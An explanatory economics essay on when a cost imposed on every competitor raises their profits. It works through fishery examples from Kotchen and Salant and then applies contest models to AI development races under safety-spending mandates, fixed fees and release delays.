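These figures compare two long-run states. Kotchen and Salant acknowledge that they leave out the transition, which matters a great deal in this example. If the ten users cut their effort to the new level as soon as the cost rose to 0.75, they would still be fishing the depleted stock. They would catch 3.68 and spend 3.75, a small loss. The stock would then recover, but even without discounting, it would take more than 200 periods of slightly higher profit to make up for what they had lost. A period here is long enough for a small, unfished stock to grow about sevenfold.

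Kotchen and Salant report in their 2011 abstract that cost increases can also be profitable in a dynamic game, where users choose their effort according to the current stock. This answers the objection that the theorem compares only long-run states, but the objection still applies to a gain as small as the one in this fishery.

### How common is convex revenue?

Kotchen and Salant call their condition "entirely reasonable" and support this with the fishery example. The example uses common functional forms, but it depends on effort having sharply diminishing returns. The exponent of 0.2 means that doubling the time at sea raises the catch from a given stock by only 15%. Their formulas imply that, with this kind of stock growth, the curve can be convex at a positive catch only if the exponent is below one third, which means that doubling the time at sea raises that catch by less than 26%.

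Fishery scientists often assume instead that doubling effort doubles the catch from a given stock. Laloë (1995) describes two standard models of this kind. In one, the Graham–Schaefer model, each unit of effort reduces the long-run stock by the same amount. The sustainable catch is then a concave function of effort, like Schiff's, and if the price is fixed, a common cost never raises profits.

In the exponential model, associated with the fishery scientist William Fox, each additional unit of effort reduces the long-run stock by the same percentage. The curve turns convex once effort exceeds twice the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. At that point, the catch is about a quarter below its maximum.

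The gain can be much larger in Fox's model than in Kotchen and Salant's example. With ten users whose effort costs 3.5% of what the first unit would earn in an unfished sea, raising that cost to 10.8% cuts effort by a third and increases each user's profit by 21%. Raising it further lowers profit. So revenue can be convex with an ordinary catch function, but only if effort is cheap and overfishing is severe. Whether a real fishery meets the condition also depends on which growth model fits its stock, and the models differ most for heavily fished stocks.

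### Where the gain comes from

The Cournot market is the special case in which one unit of effort always produces one unit of output, so F(X) = X. Average revenue is then the price, and total revenue is price times quantity. In this case, Kotchen and Salant's condition becomes Seade's condition on the demand curve.

The mathematics is the same in the Cournot example and the fishery, but different people bear the losses. In the Cournot example, with an elasticity of 0.5, output fell and customers lost more than the firms gained. In the fishery, a 50% rise in unit cost increases output by 9%, and buyers lose nothing at a fixed price.

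If a larger catch lowers the price of fish, buyers gain as well, but it is harder for the users to profit. Kotchen and Salant show that the theorem still holds when R(X) includes the change in price. They also add a linear demand curve to the fishery and show that profits can still rise if the price responds only weakly to the catch.

With ten users and a cost of 0.50, a small cost increase raises profits only if each extra unit of catch lowers the price by less than about 0.038. That requires a price elasticity of demand above roughly five, meaning that a 1% lower price increases sales by more than about 5%. A fishery that supplies a small part of a large market could meet that condition, but one that supplies most of its market probably couldn't.

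This is the opposite of the condition on demand in the Cournot market, where a common cost can raise profits when customers barely respond to the price. In the fishery, users gain by selling more, so they need customers who will buy the extra catch without a large fall in price.

### Unequal users and new entrants

Kotchen and Salant also consider two users with different costs, one slightly below the average and one slightly above it. Aggregate effort depends only on the average cost, so it is the same as if both users had that cost. If both would gain from a cost increase when their costs are identical, both still gain when their costs differ by a small enough amount. The proof relies on continuity and gives no bound on how large the difference can be.

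In the two-user example above, both users gain only if their starting costs are close. When the average cost rises from 2 to 3, users who start with costs of 1.9 and 2.1 both gain. If they start at 1.8 and 2.2, the low-cost user's profit falls from 4.64 to 4.29, while the high-cost user's rises from 2.24 to 3.09. Their combined profit still rises, but the low-cost user would have reason to oppose the measure.

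Higher profits also attract newcomers. To study entry, Kotchen and Salant assume a fixed population of people who choose between using the resource and doing something else. A cost increase that raises users' profits draws people in until both activities pay the same. If the other activity pays better when fewer people do it, everyone ends up better off, including those who never use the resource. If it pays a constant amount, entry brings users' profits back to where they started and leaves more people using the resource.

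The argument assumes that the number of users can change by fractions. In the ten-user fishery, an eleventh user facing a cost of 0.75 would earn 0.044. If users could earn 0.0528 elsewhere, nobody would enter, and the original ten would keep their gain. A larger gain would be more likely to attract another user.

### How high the cost can go

Users stop gaining from higher costs long before effort falls to the efficient level. That level is the one a single owner would choose, where revenue exceeds cost by the most, and total revenue can't be convex there. So near that level, a further rise in cost always lowers the users' profits.

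But a tax that reduces effort to the efficient level can still leave users better off than no tax, even if the government keeps all the revenue. As the tax increases, profits rise and then fall, but they may stay above their starting level. Kotchen and Salant show this by setting the fishery's cost of effort to zero. Without a tax, two users put in a total of 14.8 units of effort and earn 1.22 each. A tax of 0.42 per unit reduces effort to the inflection point and raises each user's profit to its peak of 1.33. The efficient level is now 1, which requires a tax of 2.5 per unit. Each user then pays 1.25 in tax and keeps 1.25, slightly more than without the tax. Users in groups of five and ten also gain.

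At the original cost of 0.50 per unit of effort, a tax that brings ten users to the efficient level of effort would lower their profit by 12%, as the table's last row shows. That tax is about 8.8 per unit, nearly 18 times the cost of the effort itself.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had reached the opposite conclusion in their 1979 book *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources*. They found that firms were "unambiguously better off" in the equilibrium without a tax than in the one with the efficient tax, if the government kept the revenue. Kotchen and Salant trace the disagreement to Dasgupta and Heal's assumption that total output is concave at every level of effort. Under that assumption, the term R − XR′ in the profit formula shrinks whenever effort falls, so any tax that reduces effort must lower profits. Kotchen and Salant accept this reasoning, but they point out that each user's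 profit can be concave in its own effort even if total output is not concave.

A tax can benefit society much more than a rule that only makes effort more expensive, because tax revenue is still available for other uses, while the extra cost of the rule is used up. A government that can spend the revenue well should therefore set the tax at the efficient level. In the ten-user fishery at the original cost, this would raise the combined value of profits and tax revenue from 0.53 to 4.67. With a fixed price, the government should tighten a costly rule only until users' profits stop rising, which happens at the inflection point. Total profits would then be 0.533 instead of 0.528, and effort would still be almost nine times the efficient level.

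This comparison treats the extra cost of a rule as pure waste. If the spending also produced a benefit, such as fewer accidents at sea, that benefit would count in addition to the change in profits and could justify a stricter rule.

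## Does an AI race behave like a common-pool resource?

The fishery's formula also describes an AI race. Developers correspond to fishing crews, development effort to days at sea, and the revenue they compete for to the catch. If each developer's share of the revenue equals its share of the effort, a small common cost raises every developer's profit exactly when total revenue R(X) is convex in aggregate effort X.

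Economists study such races as contests, in which players exert effort to win a prize. Kotchen and Salant call contests and commons "isomorphic", meaning they have the same mathematical structure. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identify conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are also equivalent to a standard contest. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) applies a contest model to AI developers and adds a risk of disaster they all share.

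This shared structure does not determine the shape of R(X). The table compares four made-up races between four identical developers. In each race, the cost of a unit of effort rises from 1 to 1.25, as if a mandate required 25 cents of safety work for every dollar spent on chips, electricity and staff. That 25% increase is far more than the 1 to 2% estimated for frontier developers, but it makes the changes easy to see. Two of the races include a shared hazard, which is the risk of a disaster that would harm every firm, whoever caused it. This risk grows with the industry's development effort.

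| Race | Total revenue, R(X) | Aggregate effort | Payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize | 100 | 75 → 60 | 6.25 → 6.25 |
| Prize that grows with effort | 10X^0.5 | 76.6 → 49.0 | 2.73 → 2.19 |
| Prize that shrinks with a shared hazard | 100e^(−0.01X) | 42.2 → 36.6 | 5.83 → 5.92 |
| Fixed prize, plus damage of 0.1X to every developer | 100 | 68.2 → 55.6 | 1.14 → 2.08 |

### A prize of fixed value

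In a fixed-prize contest, firms spend effort to win a prize of given value, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this model in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on capturing wealth that already exists. If the prize is V, a firm that puts in effort x at a unit cost of c has an expected profit of

profit = Vx/X − cx

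One more unit of effort raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The firm expands until V(X − x)/X² equals c. With n identical firms, this gives

X = V(n − 1)/(nc)

With four developers and a prize of 100, aggregate effort is 75/c, where c is the unit cost of effort. When c rises from 1 to 1.25, aggregate effort falls from 75 to 60, so total spending stays at 75. The developers spend three quarters of the prize competing for it, and each keeps V/n² = 100/4² = 6.25.

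If one developer's rivals had kept their effort unchanged, the higher cost would have cut its profit from 6.25 to 2.61. Because the rivals cut back, its profit stays at exactly 6.25. Average revenue is V/X, so the curvature E is 2 at every level of effort, which is the boundary between a cost increase raising profits and lowering them.

It is simpler to see this by writing profit in terms of spending. Let s = cx be a firm's spending and S be total spending. The firm's share of effort equals its share of spending, so its profit is Vs/S − s, which doesn't contain c. When c rises, firms spend the same amount as before, but each dollar buys less effort.

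The same reasoning applies to any race for a fixed prize in which only the ratios between the firms' efforts matter. One example is the "limited liability" contest in *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012), in which firms borrow money to compete and the losers go bankrupt without repaying it. Because mandatory safety costs leave profits unchanged in a fixed-prize race, even a slight dependence of the prize on effort can determine whether developers gain or lose.

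### A prize that grows with effort

More development may produce better models, which attract more customers. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, gives the example of several firms doing research to win a monopoly, where the knowledge they all generate adds to the winner's profit. He assumes that each further unit of effort adds to the prize, but less than the unit before it, so R(X) is concave. A common cost therefore lowers profits in every contest that fits his assumptions.

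The table uses R = 10X^0.5, five times the prize in Chung's own example. Average revenue is then 10X^(−0.5), and each developer expands until

10X^(−0.5) − 1.25X^(−0.5) = c

This gives X = (8.75/c)². When unit cost rises to 1.25, total revenue falls by 17.5 but total spending falls by only 15.3, so each developer loses about 0.55.

Chung proves that firms in such contests always put in more effort than would maximise their combined profit. In the version shown in the table, the four developers would do best with a total effort of 25, which would earn them 6.25 each. They put in three times as much and earn 2.73 each. The higher cost brings total effort closer to 25, but the developers lose more from paying it than they gain from each other's reduced effort.

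Therefore, even if AI developers race too hard, a common cost might not help them. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development has the structure of a tragedy of the commons. His conditions include that each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, that all would do better if all held back, and that agreements are hard to enforce. The race for a growing prize can meet all of these conditions. If each developer had to choose between its actual effort in the table and a quarter of the best total effort, it would earn more from its actual effort, which is larger, whatever its rivals chose, but a common cost would still lower its profit.

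### A hazard that shrinks the prize

In the table's third race, each unit of effort carries a chance of about 1% of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. The chance of getting through the race without one is e^(−0.01X). Each developer's best choice now satisfies

e^(−0.01X)(75/X − 0.25) = c

The higher cost cuts effort from 42.2 to 36.6, which raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 66% to 69%. Expected revenue rises by 3.8 and spending by 3.5, so the developers' expected profit rises slightly.

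Expected revenue is convex here because separate risks overlap. The first unit of effort puts the whole prize at risk, and each later unit adds less expected loss because an earlier disaster may already have destroyed the prize. But the possible gain is small, since profit would never exceed 6.25, what each developer would earn with no hazard, however high the cost went.

If the prize instead fell by the same amount with every unit of effort, the gain would disappear. Let R = 100 − 0.4X. A developer's revenue is then

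(x/X)(100 − 0.4X) = 100x/X − 0.4x

The last term is the same as an extra cost of 0.4 per unit of the developer's own effort. Each developer already bears all the damage it causes, and they otherwise compete for a fixed prize, so a common cost leaves profit at 6.25. Chowdhury and Sheremeta mention a "rent-shrinking" contest of this type, from a 1996 paper by Alexeev and Leitzel.

The higher cost can instead lower profit if the hazard accelerates as effort grows. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−0.0001X²), so that early effort is almost harmless and later effort is increasingly dangerous. The higher cost then raises that chance from 78% to 83%, but profit falls from 7.28 to 7.13 because R(X) is concave until effort reaches about 71. Worries about AI often take this form because they concern models much more capable than today's. A serious hazard can therefore justify a mandate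 on other grounds even if the mandate doesn't raise profits.

### Damage beyond the prize

A disaster can also cost developers more than the prize. It could lead to lawsuits, drive customers away from their other products or bring costly new rules. In the table's fourth race, every developer suffers damage of 0.1 for each unit of aggregate effort, however much of that effort is its own:

payoff = 100x/X − cx − 0.1X

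Each developer increases its effort until 75/X = c + 0.1, where X is the industry's total effort and c is the cost per unit of effort. One more unit does 0.4 of damage across the industry, but the developer that adds it bears only 0.1. When c rises from 1 to 1.25, each developer puts in less effort. It spends 0.32 more in total but suffers 1.26 less damage, so its payoff rises from 1.14 to 2.08.

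Kotchen and Salant's theorem doesn't cover this race, because the developers don't share the damage in proportion to their effort. The race also doesn't need convexity for a common cost to raise profits. If the developers competed only for the fixed prize, a common cost would leave their profits unchanged. With any damage at all, the cost raises profits, though the gain is smaller when the damage is smaller.

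If the prize grows with effort, the damage has to outweigh the lost revenue. In the table's second race, adding damage proportional to X would make a small cost increase worthwhile only if the damage to each developer exceeded about 8% of its revenue.

Harm affects a company's profit only if it costs the company money. A developer's managers may also care about deaths or wars that its models could cause, so a safety cost imposed on every developer could leave them better off even if profits fell. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the worst disasters could do far more harm than any developer would have to pay for.

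The gains and losses would be much smaller under a realistic mandate. If unit cost rose by 2% instead of 25%, profit would fall by 2% in the race for a growing prize and rise by about 0.2% in the race where the hazard shrinks the prize exponentially. In the race where damage extends beyond the prize, the payoff would rise from 1.14 to 1.23.

### Knowledge doesn't run out

Unlike catching fish, using a training method doesn't leave less of it for rivals, who can learn it from published papers, openly released models and staff they hire away. Customers' budgets are more like fish, because money spent on one developer's model can't be spent on another's. The commons analogy therefore fits competition for existing customers better than it fits research.

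Chowdhury and Sheremeta discuss a contest between two players in which each one's effort partly benefits the other. This spillover raises both players' payoffs but doesn't change how much effort either chooses, because neither controls the other's effort. They warn more generally that two contests can lead to the same effort but different payoffs.

Suppose four developers compete for a fixed prize of 100, and each gains 0.1 for every unit of effort its rivals put in. When the unit cost of effort rises from 1 to 1.25 for all four, their total effort falls from 75 to 60, as it did without spillovers. But each developer learns less from the others, so its profit falls from 11.88 to 10.75.

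If developers face both this spillover and the damage from a shared hazard, the two pull in opposite directions. Let b be the benefit to a developer from each unit of a rival's effort, and let d be the damage from each unit of anyone's effort. Each developer's payoff is then

payoff = 6.25 − 56.25(d − b)/(c + d)

In a race for a fixed prize, a higher common cost c raises this payoff exactly when d is greater than b, meaning that the last unit of a rival's effort harms a developer more through the hazard than it helps through shared knowledge. Secrecy lowers b, so a mandate is more likely to help developers who keep their methods secret.

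### What revenue and spending can tell us

AI revenue has grown quickly alongside investment. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026) and was above $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were expected to increase their combined capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026).

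Revenue and spending could rise together even if the prize did not grow with effort, so this pattern does not show that a common cost would lower profits. In a fixed-prize race, four developers always spend a combined three quarters of the prize. If wider adoption doubled the prize, they would double their spending, even though the extra spending had created none of the extra revenue.

The figures don't show the curvature of R(X) either. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled while the four companies' capital spending rose by 77%. The whole curve probably moved up as models improved and customers found new uses for them. If the curve had not moved, these numbers would mean that average revenue rises with effort, which contradicts a basic assumption of the model. A concave curve, R = kX^0.5, fits the same numbers if k rose by about 50%.

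The figures are also not directly comparable. Capital spending buys data centres that earn revenue for years, and the four companies use them for much besides AI models. The companies are doing much of this spending in the hope of future revenue, so current sales are a poor measure of the prize developers hope to win.

A better test would be an event that raised every developer's costs without changing demand, such as a sudden rise in chip prices. Economists could then measure how much revenue the industry lost as developers reduced their effort. They would need to observe at least two such reductions to tell whether each further cut in effort lowered revenue by more or less than the one before.

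### When the winner takes most

In an AI race, unlike in the fishery, a small lead might bring one developer most of the customers. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compares three ways of awarding a prize: dividing it in proportion to performance, holding a lottery with chances proportional to performance, or giving it all to the best performer. Firms that care only about expected profit behave the same way under the first two rules, because a quarter of the prize is worth as much to them as a one-in-four chance of all of it.

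Giving the whole prize to the best performer makes the race much more wasteful. In Cason and colleagues' model, two players compete for a prize of 100, and their performance depends on both effort and luck. In the version with less luck, equilibrium effort is 70.7 and the expected payoff is zero if the best performer takes the whole prize. Under the other rules, effort is 34.6 and the expected payoff is 38.

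Even in this model, a cost common to all players changes how much effort they choose but not their expected payoffs, because the cost parameter cancels out under all three rules. So although a winner-take-all race leaves developers with less profit than a shared prize would, that alone doesn't make a safety cost profitable.

Cason and colleagues also ran the contests with people in a laboratory. In both the lottery and the shared contest, participants put in more effort and earned less than they would have in equilibrium, and the excess effort was greater in the lottery. Participants who valued winning for its own sake put in more effort, while those who were more risk-averse put in less.

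AI developers may also want to win for reasons other than money. If each of the four developers valued victory itself at 20, on top of the prize of 100, they would spend 90 in total and each make a profit of 2.5, whether the unit cost was 1 or 1.25. If their effort also created a shared hazard, with the damage of 0.1X from the table, raising the unit cost from 1 to 1.25 would increase each developer's profit by a fifth more than it does in the table.

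### A race that may end

Users of a fishery collect any gain from a mandate year after year, but an AI race could end permanently, for instance if one developer's system became so capable that nobody could catch up. Developers could not then recover the cost of a mandate in later years.

Although an AI race ends only once, mandatory safety costs could still raise developers' profits. The fixed-prize contest describes a single competition, and a developer benefits as soon as its rivals cut back, whereas fishing crews have to wait for the stock to recover. But a law can't undo past spending, so if developers have bought most of their chips before it takes effect, it can restrain only their remaining effort.

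Time also affects the value of the prize. In a simple patent race, each firm pays for its research at the start, and success then arrives at random, sooner if the firms' total effort is larger. Because money counts for less the later it arrives, the prize's expected value today is

R(X) = VX/(X + k)

where k is larger the more the firms dislike waiting. If they don't mind waiting at all, k is zero and the race becomes the fixed-prize contest. Otherwise R(X) rises with effort and is concave, so a common cost lowers profits.

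With a prize of 100 and a k of 5, waiting reduces the value of the prize to 93.5 at the original unit cost. Raising the unit cost to 1.25 lowers that value to 91.9 and each developer's profit from 5.46 to 5.28. Developers who are impatient for the prize therefore need some other benefit from a slower race, such as a smaller shared hazard, for a common cost to raise their profits.

### Chips, power and researchers

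Developers do compete for some of the same scarce resources, including advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers. A developer that buys more of these raises the price for the others, which is close to what happens in a fishery.

But this resemblance doesn't mean that a cost imposed on every developer raises profits. Suppose the prize is fixed at 100 and each unit of aggregate effort, X, raises the price of inputs by 0.01. The price increase costs the industry 0.01X², leaving revenue of 100 − 0.01X², which is concave. If a mandate adds 0.25 to the cost of each unit of effort, aggregate effort falls from 47.2 to 42.2 and inputs become cheaper, but each developer's profit still falls from 7.64 to 7.36. Suppliers also lose, because they sell less at a lower price.

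If the supply of chips were completely fixed, chip suppliers would bear the whole cost of a safety mandate. Suppose each developer is too small to influence the price of a chip, and the mandate adds $1,000 to the cost of using one. Developers would be willing to pay $1,000 less for each chip. The price would fall by that amount, all the chips would still be sold, and developers' profits and effort wouldn't change. The mandate therefore couldn't reduce a shared hazard by slowing the race.

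### Public trust

Public trust is a better candidate for a commons, and a mandate that protected it could raise developers' profits. One developer's accident could make customers wary of every AI model, or lead a government to restrict the whole industry. Like a fish stock, trust can run down and recover slowly, and a developer that risks it bears only part of the possible loss.

Whether a common cost helps depends on how an accident hurts developers. If customers spend less on AI and every developer loses sales in proportion to its share, the prize shrinks, and a common cost helps only if R(X) is convex. If the accident also brings legal costs or damages the developers' other businesses, the race resembles the last one in the table, where a common cost can help even if R(X) isn't convex.

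Trust depends on both how much work developers do and how carefully they do it. The table includes the cost of the required safety work but no reduction in damage from it. If that work also reduced the damage per unit of effort from 0.1 to 0.08, each developer's payoff in the last race would be 2.87 instead of 2.08.

An accident can also help some developers, though, because customers may blame the one that caused it and move to a rival they consider safer. That rival then has less reason to want everyone to slow down. Trust works like a shared fish stock only to the extent that customers and governments don't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

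## Does it matter whether the mandate is a fixed sum, a share of spending or a delay?

In the races above, a mandate raised the cost of each unit of development. A law can also charge every developer a fixed sum, set how developers divide their budgets, or delay their model releases. Even when these rules cost a developer the same amount, some can raise profits while others lower them.

### A fixed sum

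A fixed sum, such as the price of an annual audit, doesn't change how firms compete, so it reduces each firm's profit by the full amount unless it is large enough to make a competitor leave the market.

Suppose each firm in the Cournot market with the demand curve P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 10 also pays 300 a year in fixed costs, which it can avoid only by closing. A mandate then adds 30 to those fixed costs.

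| | Firms | Price | Gross profit per firm | Fixed costs per firm | Net profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 4 | 28 | 324 | 300 | 24 |
| Mandate, nobody leaves | 4 | 28 | 324 | 330 | −6 |
| Mandate, one firm leaves | 3 | 32.5 | 506 | 330 | 176 |

The mandate turns each firm's profit of 24 into a loss of 6. If one firm then closes, each of the other three earns 176, about seven times what it earned before the law. The firm that closed, which earned 24 before the law, now earns nothing, and customers pay a higher price.

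A fixed sum raises the surviving firms' profits only if it is between 24 and 182. In that range, one of the four firms leaves and the other three earn more than they did before the law. Below 24, no firm leaves, so all four earn less. Between 182 and 206, one firm still has to leave, but the other three earn less than they did before the law.

Since the four firms are identical, the example doesn't determine which one leaves. Each loses 6 a year while all four stay but would earn 176 a year if another left, so all four might stay for a long time. Past spending makes them stay longer. A firm that has already paid its 300, for example by buying chips it can't resell, saves only the 30 by closing, so it will stay as long as its gross profit exceeds 30.

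A fixed sum can also keep out new firms, whose entry eroded the gains from a common cost in the fishery. Suppose demand grows to P = 115 − Q. Without a mandate, a fifth firm can enter profitably, and all five then earn 6 each. With the mandate, a fifth firm would lose 24, so it stays out and the original four earn 111 each.

The largest AI developers seem unlikely to leave the market, because the estimated compliance costs are small next to their revenue. A fixed sum would therefore mostly reduce their profits.

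### A share of spending

If developers must spend a set amount on safety for each unit of development, their marginal cost rises, which gives them a reason to develop less. When they compete for shared revenue, whether their profits rise depends on the convexity condition.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal of this kind in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published in May 2024. They call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A company that had spent nothing on safety would have to add 50 cents of safety work to every dollar of other research, raising the cost of advancing its models by 50%. The increase would be about 43% for a company that already spent 5% of its budget on safety.

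The table applies a 50% increase to the four races between four developers from the previous section. In these races, the safety work only adds cost and does not reduce the risk for a given amount of development.

| Race | Development effort | Payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize | 75 → 50 | 6.25 → 6.25 |
| Prize that grows with effort | 76.6 → 34.0 | 2.73 → 1.82 |
| Prize that shrinks with a shared hazard | 42.2 → 32.3 | 5.83 → 5.99 |
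| Fixed prize, plus damage to every developer | 68.2 → 46.9 | 1.14 → 2.73 |

In the fixed-prize race, the developers spend 75 in total both before and after the rule, but 25 of that goes to safety under the rule. If the prize grows with effort, the same rule cuts each developer's profit by a third.

The effect on profits also depends on whether the law requires a share of revenue or a share of the research budget. In the fixed-prize race, requiring developers to spend 10% of their revenue on safety would reduce the prize from 100 to 90 and each developer's profit from 6.25 to 5.63. The developers would spend less on the race, but the saving would not make up for the smaller prize.

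The one-third figure remains a proposal, and none of the European and state laws described earlier sets a share of spending. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for internal controls and audits but lets each company decide how much it devotes to research (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). In June 2024, Hinton doubted that companies would set aside a third of their computing power, though he was more hopeful about a rule that bound them all (BNN Bloomberg, 2024, *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity Geoffrey Hinton says*). OpenAI had pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on research into controlling superintelligent systems (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

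Any such rule needs a definition of safety research. If a developer can relabel work it was going to do anyway, its marginal cost barely rises and it has little reason to cut back. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a remedy in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code produced with the computing power they count towards safety. A company that used that computing power to improve its own models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of perhaps 5% of computing power and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

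### A fixed budget

A developer's budget may be fixed because its investors have put in a set amount or because it already has all the chips and electricity it can get. If every developer's budget is fixed, a safety mandate moves money from speed to safety without changing total spending. Four equal developers still each have a one-in-four chance of winning.

With a delay, the convexity condition no longer applies, because no developer spends more or saves anything by cutting back. The delay lowers the risk of a disaster but also postpones the winner's earnings. A developer gains if the lower risk is worth more to it than earning sooner.

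Suppose the mandate delays the prize by six months and developers discount future income at 10% a year. The delay reduces the prize's present value by about 4.7%. If the risk of losing the prize is 10% without the mandate, the mandate has to cut that risk to 5.6% to make up for the delay. If the risk is below 4.7% without the mandate, even removing it entirely wouldn't make up for the delay.

A cut in research may cause a disproportionately small delay. In Gan's model of three competing developers, reducing the share of computing power that goes to capability research (work that makes models more powerful) from 50% to 25% lengthens the final stretch of development from 18 months to 22. The delay is short because halving the computing power slows research by less than half, and the total supply of computing power keeps growing. At the model's discount rate of 3% a year, the four-month delay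 reduces the value of the prize by about 1%. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate any real company's progress.

A rule on the safety share alone also lets developers decide where the money comes from. Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% and finds that they also increase their research share, from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for serving customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from an assumed 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall further if the developers didn't also speed up their research. The model leaves customer revenue out of developers' payoffs, so they lose nothing by giving up their customers. A real company would lose its sales, so it would probably shift much less.

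The AI Futures Project would prevent that shift with a second minimum, reserving perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers. With another 25% reserved for safety, only 5% would remain for capability research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a similar reallocation, but only once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing models.

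The AI Futures Project expects the 70% minimum to let companies keep earning revenue, but it would also give them much more to sell. Gan calculates from one leading developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. If that company had to raise the customer share from 27% to 70% without changing its total spending, it would have 2.6 times as much computing power behind its sales. When every developer expands at once, prices fall, and if the elasticity of total demand is below one, their combined revenue falls too. A common cost raised profits in the Cournot market under this kind of demand because it made firms cut their output, whereas the customer minimum would make them increase it.

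### A delay before release

A mandatory delay postpones the income from a new model, but also the day a rival's model replaces it. The gain from later replacement depends on how long a model normally stays ahead.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests of language models into a capabilities index. It reported in 2026 that GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

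Suppose the leading model earns its developer $100 million a week until another model overtakes it, and then earns nothing. Each model costs $500 million to develop. A model that leads for seven weeks brings in $700 million and makes a profit of $200 million.

Now suppose a law makes every developer wait four weeks before releasing a finished model. If developers keep building new models at the same pace, every release comes four weeks later and the gaps between releases stay at seven weeks. The model leading when the law takes effect keeps its lead for eleven weeks instead of seven, which is worth an extra $400 million to its developer. Every later model still leads for seven weeks, but its developer earns the money four weeks later and so loses about $5 million in interest at 10% a year.

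The effect is much larger if the law permanently lengthens the gap between releases to eleven weeks, for instance because staff can't finish one model while they are testing another. The table shows what the industry would earn.

| Time between releases | Revenue per model | Cost per model | Industry profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $700 million | $500 million | $1.49 billion |
| 11 weeks, same cost per model | $1,100 million | $500 million | $2.84 billion |
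| 11 weeks, same cost per week | $1,100 million | $786 million | $1.49 billion |

If a model costs the same however long the gap between releases is, profit nearly doubles, because the industry pays for fewer models. Developers would then be worse off only if customers responded to the slower progress by cutting their weekly spending by more than 26%. But developers pay salaries and run data centres every week. If they keep spending at the same rate during the extra four weeks, each model makes a larger profit but the industry releases fewer, so its yearly profit stays at $1.49 billion.

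The seven-week figure is only a rough guide to how long a model earns money. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, including some too small to be statistically significant. The new leader can come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its own o1-mini. A developer can also keep customers after losing first place, since many of them don't switch when a competitor releases a new model. Delaying rivals' releases is worth less to such a developer than the example suggests.

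Developers outside the mandate limit how long a delay can last and still raise profits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a scenario in which a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped. A delay of several months would use up much of that lead.

### A model of release timing

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, concludes that any mandatory delay leaves society worse off than no rule. Qi describes the paper as "preliminary and incomplete", and it hasn't been peer reviewed.

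In Qi's model, two firms each decide when to release an AI system. The system gets better and safer the longer they work on it, with diminishing returns, and income is worth less the later it arrives. Whoever releases first gets the larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. In that example, a firm without competitors would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units). With a competitor, each firm wants to release slightly before the other, which brings the first release forward to 0.38.

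Qi then assumes that a firm must announce that its model is finished, stop improving it and wait for a fixed period before releasing it. According to the paper, firms announce earlier by the full length of the wait, so they release on the same date as before but with a worse model.

The paper's equations don't support that step. The wait reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same percentage, so it doesn't change when a firm prefers to go first. The firms would announce the model at 0.38, when they would otherwise have released it, and release the same model later. They would lose some interest on their income, but quality wouldn't fall. In Qi's example, a wait of half the original development time would reduce each firm's payoff by about 2%.

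Qi accepts that the result depends on freezing the model during the wait, and expects a delay to improve quality if firms may keep working on it. But if announcing costs nothing, firms could announce early, keep working and release at 0.38 as before, so a short wait would change nothing.

In the same model, firms have a reason to welcome a different rule, a common date before which neither may release. Qi shows that both gain if they can commit to such a date, and a law could impose one. If both released at time 0.38, as Qi describes, each would earn 0.153. Either could instead earn 0.215 by letting the other go first and releasing an improved AI model at 2.40. If neither could release before 2.40, they would divide the market equally and each would earn 0.358.

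A minimum quality standard has the same effect, because quality depends only on development time. The standard that Qi considers best for society would move both releases to time 2.64 and give each firm a profit of 0.357, almost exactly what it would earn at the date the firms would choose for themselves. Here a uniform safety standard raises every developer's profit by a large amount. But the model assumes that the extra months of development cost firms nothing except the delay in income, and that the rule covers every competitor.

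### Safety that pays for itself

Some safety work raises a developer's profit even if its rivals compete as hard as before. Customers may pay more for a model they trust, and fewer accidents mean fewer claims for damages. A strict rule may also push a company to find a better way of working. The business economist Michael Porter proposed this effect for environmental rules in the 1990s, and it is known as the Porter hypothesis.

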